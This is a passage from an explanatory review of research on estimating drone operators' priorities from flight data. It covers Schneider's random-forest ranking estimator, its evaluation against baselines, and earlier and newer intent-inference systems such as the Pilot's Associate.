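Operators may then carry those priorities into the rest of the mission. In the air traffic experiment with students, repeated questions changed how participants handled traffic, and Schneider's operators had to consider the same nine goals roughly every five minutes. Goals that seldom affected their flying were as prominent on the screen as those that always did.

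There is a reasonable case that the operators did not invent every preference on the spot. They were experienced and regularly had to choose between saving fuel and arriving sooner. If they had invented all their preferences, their rankings would probably have been closer to random. But the rankings would also agree somewhat if the operators all interpreted the words on the screen similarly and worked out a sensible order from them.

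As with the driving questionnaires, researchers could measure this effect by having some operators rank the goals only once, near the end of a mission, and comparing their rankings and flying with everyone else's.

Another test would compare rankings with choices. At some pauses, an operator could choose between two routes, one that saves fuel and one that arrives sooner, without seeing the list of goals. If operators who rank time on station above time on target usually pick the route that saves fuel, that would be evidence that the rankings reflect how they would act. Schneider collected no data on mission performance, but the simulator recorded more than 115,000 events, such as changes in speed and altitude, which he used to train a program to estimate the rankings.

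Choices like these would be a fairer test than the outcome of a mission. Hung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild*, warn against systems that treat an intention as valid only if it came true. They studied people who meant to speak but never did. Similarly, a drone pilot can want to save fuel above all but burn a lot of it because a controller has ordered the drone to climb. The flight records would suggest that the pilot didn't care about fuel. The best argument for asking operators directly is that their rankings would record such intentions even when the mission turned out differently.

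If a ranking is meant to give instructions, it matters less whether the pilot had those priorities before ranking them. A pilot who decides that arriving on time comes first only while dragging the goals into order has still given the auto-router a useful instruction, and Schneider wants operators to be able to set the order whenever they like. But he also wants an assistant to work out the order when nobody has stopped to ask. That assistant would have to match the priorities pilots have while they are busy flying, and the study observed only the ones they gave while the mission was paused.

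## Estimating an operator's priorities from system data

A crew can't stop every five minutes during a strike to rank nine goals. For an auto-router to follow their priorities, a program has to estimate them from data the system already records, such as the aircraft's position, the weather and the controls the operator is using. Schneider trained such a program on the rankings from his study. Cockpit designers had been inferring pilots' goals from their actions since the 1980s, and had found that even a good guess causes trouble if the pilot can't see it.

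### The Pilot's Associate and its successors

In the mid-1980s, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA gave Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas about $40 million each to develop a Pilot's Associate, a set of programs meant to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter as a capable colleague would. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) counts more than 15 major programmes of this kind in at least five countries, at a conservatively estimated cost of $240 million. The two largest inferred what a pilot was trying to do, mainly by deducing it from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. They used the result to rearrange displays, suggest plans or carry out tasks.

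The US Army's version, for two-pilot helicopters, held a model of every task a crew might perform and compared the crew's actions with patterns typical of each to infer what the crew was doing. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) gives the example of small-arms fire, which the aircraft's sensors could not detect. If the pilot swerved, swung a weapon round and started sending messages, the program inferred that the crew had met an unexpected threat and changed the displays to suit.

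A pilot may distrust such a program even when it is right. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller imagine a driver who decides during a conversation to stop for milk. The car's navigation aid then directs the driver to turn right. Unless the display shows the new destination, the driver can't tell whether the turn leads to the shop or follows the old route. Funk and Miller think the original Pilot's Associate acted too independently in this way. A system that adapts by itself saves the pilot work but is harder to predict than one that waits for instructions.

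The helicopter designers therefore added four small buttons to each pilot's panel. The buttons showed the program's current estimate of the mission phase, each pilot's main task and the associate's own main task, and a pilot could press them to correct the estimate. Eight pilots tried the system in a simulator and rated the buttons' usefulness between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. They reported that the program frequently recognised when they were responding to a threat, but sometimes indicated a response when they meant to fly on.

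The reference answer was the pilots' recollection, given in a questionnaire after their last flights. The simulator version could infer only that one task, and no crew flew with the associate but without the buttons. The ratings show that pilots liked being able to see and correct the inference, but they don't show how accurate it was or whether the buttons made pilots trust it.

Schneider objects that associate systems encode their model of intent in a network that neither the pilot nor other programs can read. These systems also rely on the assumption that pilots want to reach their goals by the methods the designers built in. A ranked list of priorities is easier to inspect, and an operator who disagrees with it can change the order.

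### From flight data to a ranking

Schneider's estimator converts the simulator's records into one snapshot for every four seconds of flying. In the estimator's fullest version, each snapshot has 113 features describing the aircraft, sensors, navigation, weather, nearby vehicles and airspace, and the operator's use of the interface. The 10.3 hours of flying give about 9,000 snapshots, but there were only 131 rankings. Schneider therefore labeled each snapshot with the ranking that the same operator had given in the most similar situation.

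He then adapted a method from Zhou and Qiu's *Random Forest for Label Ranking* (2016). A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts snapshots with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest restricted airspace is within 5 km. To build a tree, the program draws a random sample of the training snapshots. At each branch, it randomly selects some features and picks the question about them that best separates snapshots with different top-ranked goals. It stops dividing a branch when all the snapshots there share a top-ranked goal, or when the tree reaches its maximum depth.

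For a new snapshot, the program follows the answers down each tree to a group of similar training snapshots. It combines their rankings into one by a points vote called a Borda count, then combines the rankings from all 25 trees in the same way. Suppose there were only four trees and three goals, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third:

| Goal | Two trees rank it | Two other trees rank it | Total points |
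|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 1st | 2nd | 10 |
| Time on station | 3rd | 1st | 8 |
| Time on target | 2nd | 3rd | 6 |

The combined ranking is custody, time on station, then time on target, an order that none of the four trees produced. The estimator needs to be able to form new rankings because nine goals can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and the study had recorded at most 131 of them.

### How close were the estimates?

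Schneider built five versions of the forest with different inputs, trained them on 16 of the 21 missions and tested them on the other five. For the snapshots nearest the pauses, the median divergence between the estimate and the operator's ranking was 0.4 to 0.45, depending on the version. Random rankings would average 0.67, so the forest's estimates were better than chance.

Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because no program could predict the arbitrary order in which an operator ranked irrelevant goals. The random selection of test missions was also unlucky, because two of the five came from operators whose goal rankings differed from everyone else's in that mission.

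Schneider also scored all 2,353 snapshots from the test missions. He compared each error with the divergence between pairs of operators in the same situation, using the middle half of those divergences as a baseline. If the forest's estimates had been about as close to an operator's ranking as another operator's ranking was, 25% of its errors would have been below this range, 50% within it and 25% above. For the best version, 40.8% were below, 42.8% within and 16.4% above. Schneider, Engle and Miller (2022) conclude from this in *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* that the forest estimates rankings more accurately than the baseline.

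That version also received the operator's identity and top priority. The top priority can only have come from the ranking the forest was meant to estimate. Schneider included it to represent an operator who names one goal and leaves the program to estimate the rest, which is a reasonable design. But a real operator would have to update that goal whenever it changed, whereas in the test it was always up to date.

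The table compares the five versions by a score that is lower, and therefore better, when fewer errors are above the baseline range and more are below it.

| Extra inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.574 |
| Top priority | 0.552 |
| Fuel measures | 0.530 |
| Fuel measures and top priority | 0.526 |
| Fuel measures, top priority and identity | 0.418 |

Adding the operator's identity produced the largest improvement, which suggests that much of the best version's advantage came from information about how particular people tend to rank goals. However, the evidence for any advantage is thin, because the five versions did not differ significantly near the pauses (p = 0.97).

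### A baseline that is easy to beat

The comparison with pairs of operators favours any program that produces an average, because a ranking that blends several operators' views will usually be closer to each of them than they are to one another. Similarly, in a round town 2 km across with homes spread evenly, the average home is 0.67 km from the centre but 0.91 km from another home picked at random. A forest that combines rankings by vote blends them in this way, so it could beat the baseline without detecting anything about an individual's current intent.

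A fairer baseline would be a single consensus ranking, calculated from the training missions and used for every snapshot. Custody, manoeuvrability and mission effects tended to rank high throughout the study, while time on station and time on target tended to rank low, so a fixed list would have matched much of the ranking. Schneider's dissertation doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether the forest would have done better.

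Stability doesn't distinguish the forest from a fixed list either. Schneider reports that the error stayed exactly the same from one snapshot to the next more than 80% of the time. An erratic estimate would annoy operators, but a fixed list never changes. The forest is worth its complexity only if its estimate changes when priorities do.

The forest failed to respond to two important events. In the third mission, the drone lost its data link and the operator temporarily could not control it. The forest's error rose sharply because the snapshots had no feature for the state of the link, so the program had no information about the change. Adding that feature might solve the problem, but in the second mission the forest also failed to respond to a generator failure that the snapshots had fully recorded.

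It had some success later in the second mission, when its error fell from 0.45 to 0.2 over about five minutes of one situation. But the trees rarely used the features describing radio and chat messages, which Schneider attributes to how rarely messages occur. This gap is serious for a drone crew, because an order to strike can change their priorities before the aircraft has moved.

### New people and new missions

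Schneider kept whole missions out of the training data, which prevented near-identical neighbouring snapshots from appearing in both training and test. He did not hold out whole operators, so the forest had almost certainly trained on other missions by the operators in the test. The results therefore can't show how well it would perform for a new operator, for whom the identity feature would be useless.

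All five test missions also followed one of the three scripts that other operators had flown in the training data. Each flight began with full tanks and burned fuel at a fairly steady rate, so the fuel measures indicated how much time had passed. These measures were among the five features that the trees used most, as was the distance to the nearest restricted airspace, which may have helped to identify the script. The forest could therefore have matched a snapshot to, say, the twentieth minute of the second mission and returned what other operators wanted at about that point. This could have worked well in the test, but it would not help on a real flight without a script.

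Schneider's data would allow stricter tests. Researchers could leave out each operator or mission script in turn, and compare the forest with a consensus ranking from the same training data. Seven operators would still be too few to say much about drone crews in general, but the tests would show whether the forest works for operators and scripts it wasn't trained on.

### What happened between the pauses?

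The labels depend on the assumption that an operator's priorities stay the same until something disturbs the situation. In the first mission, for example, Schneider labelled both periods of watching the compound with the ranking the operators gave in the first period. The assumption is plausible but untested, since the operators gave no ranking in the second period.

If a pilot's priorities shifted between pauses, the scoring would count the forest as wrong for following the shift and right for missing it. The results near the pauses depend least on the assumption that priorities stay the same between pauses, so the median error of 0.4 to 0.45 is better evidence than the percentages for all 2,353 snapshots. Researchers could test this assumption by adding pauses at random times and keeping those rankings out of the training data.

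### Newer attempts to infer intent

Most recent studies estimate what an operator is trying to do rather than how they want it done. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) presents Psychic, a program that infers a remote robot operator's goal from their movements. It is designed to detect subtle movements that earlier methods often ignore, because these can signal a sudden change of intent. If researchers use the target the robot finally reaches as the reference answer, an operator who switched from one object to another will appear to have wanted the second all along. Hung and colleagues warn against this kind of scoring by outcome.

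*I See What You Want* (2026) uses the visual history of a remotely controlled robot to predict both the operator's current action and the immediate mission it serves. Earlier systems often combined the two, but the paper separates them because one action can serve several goals. Each prediction has its own reference answer, so a program that identifies the action but predicts the wrong mission no longer gets full credit. An observer can usually label an action from a recording, but to be sure of its purpose, a researcher has to assign the mission or ask the operator.

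*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue platform on which a drone would support the operator of a ground robot. The platform records actions and mission context so that a program can infer the operator's intent at several levels, from the overall objective down to individual controls. The program would assign each possible intention a probability and update it as the operator acts, but it is still in development and has no estimates to score yet. The same approach could help a drone pilot, because an assistant could ask a question when two rankings of the pilot's priorities seemed equally likely and stay quiet when one was clearly more likely.

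Another way to judge an estimate is by the behaviour it produces. In *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2020) start with numbers for how much someone values speed, stealth and safety, rather than inferring those priorities. They score a robot's path by how far the demands must drop before the path satisfies them. If a pilot asks for 0.8 on speed and a route offers 0.72, the speed demand must drop by 10%. A route that is stealthier than requested isn't penalised, whereas an earlier measure could treat the extra stealth as a mismatch and make the robot replan unnecessarily.

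The researchers took their reference answer from 50 people recruited online, who ranked paths by how well they fitted a description such as "go stealthily and quickly". The measure's rankings correlated with the raters' average ranking. But the raters were judging someone else's stated wishes, and the researchers had chosen the numbers to represent those wishes. In an equivalent test for a drone crew, the auto-router would plan one route from the estimated priorities and another from the crew's own ranking. The crew would then say whether they would accept each route, without being told which was which.
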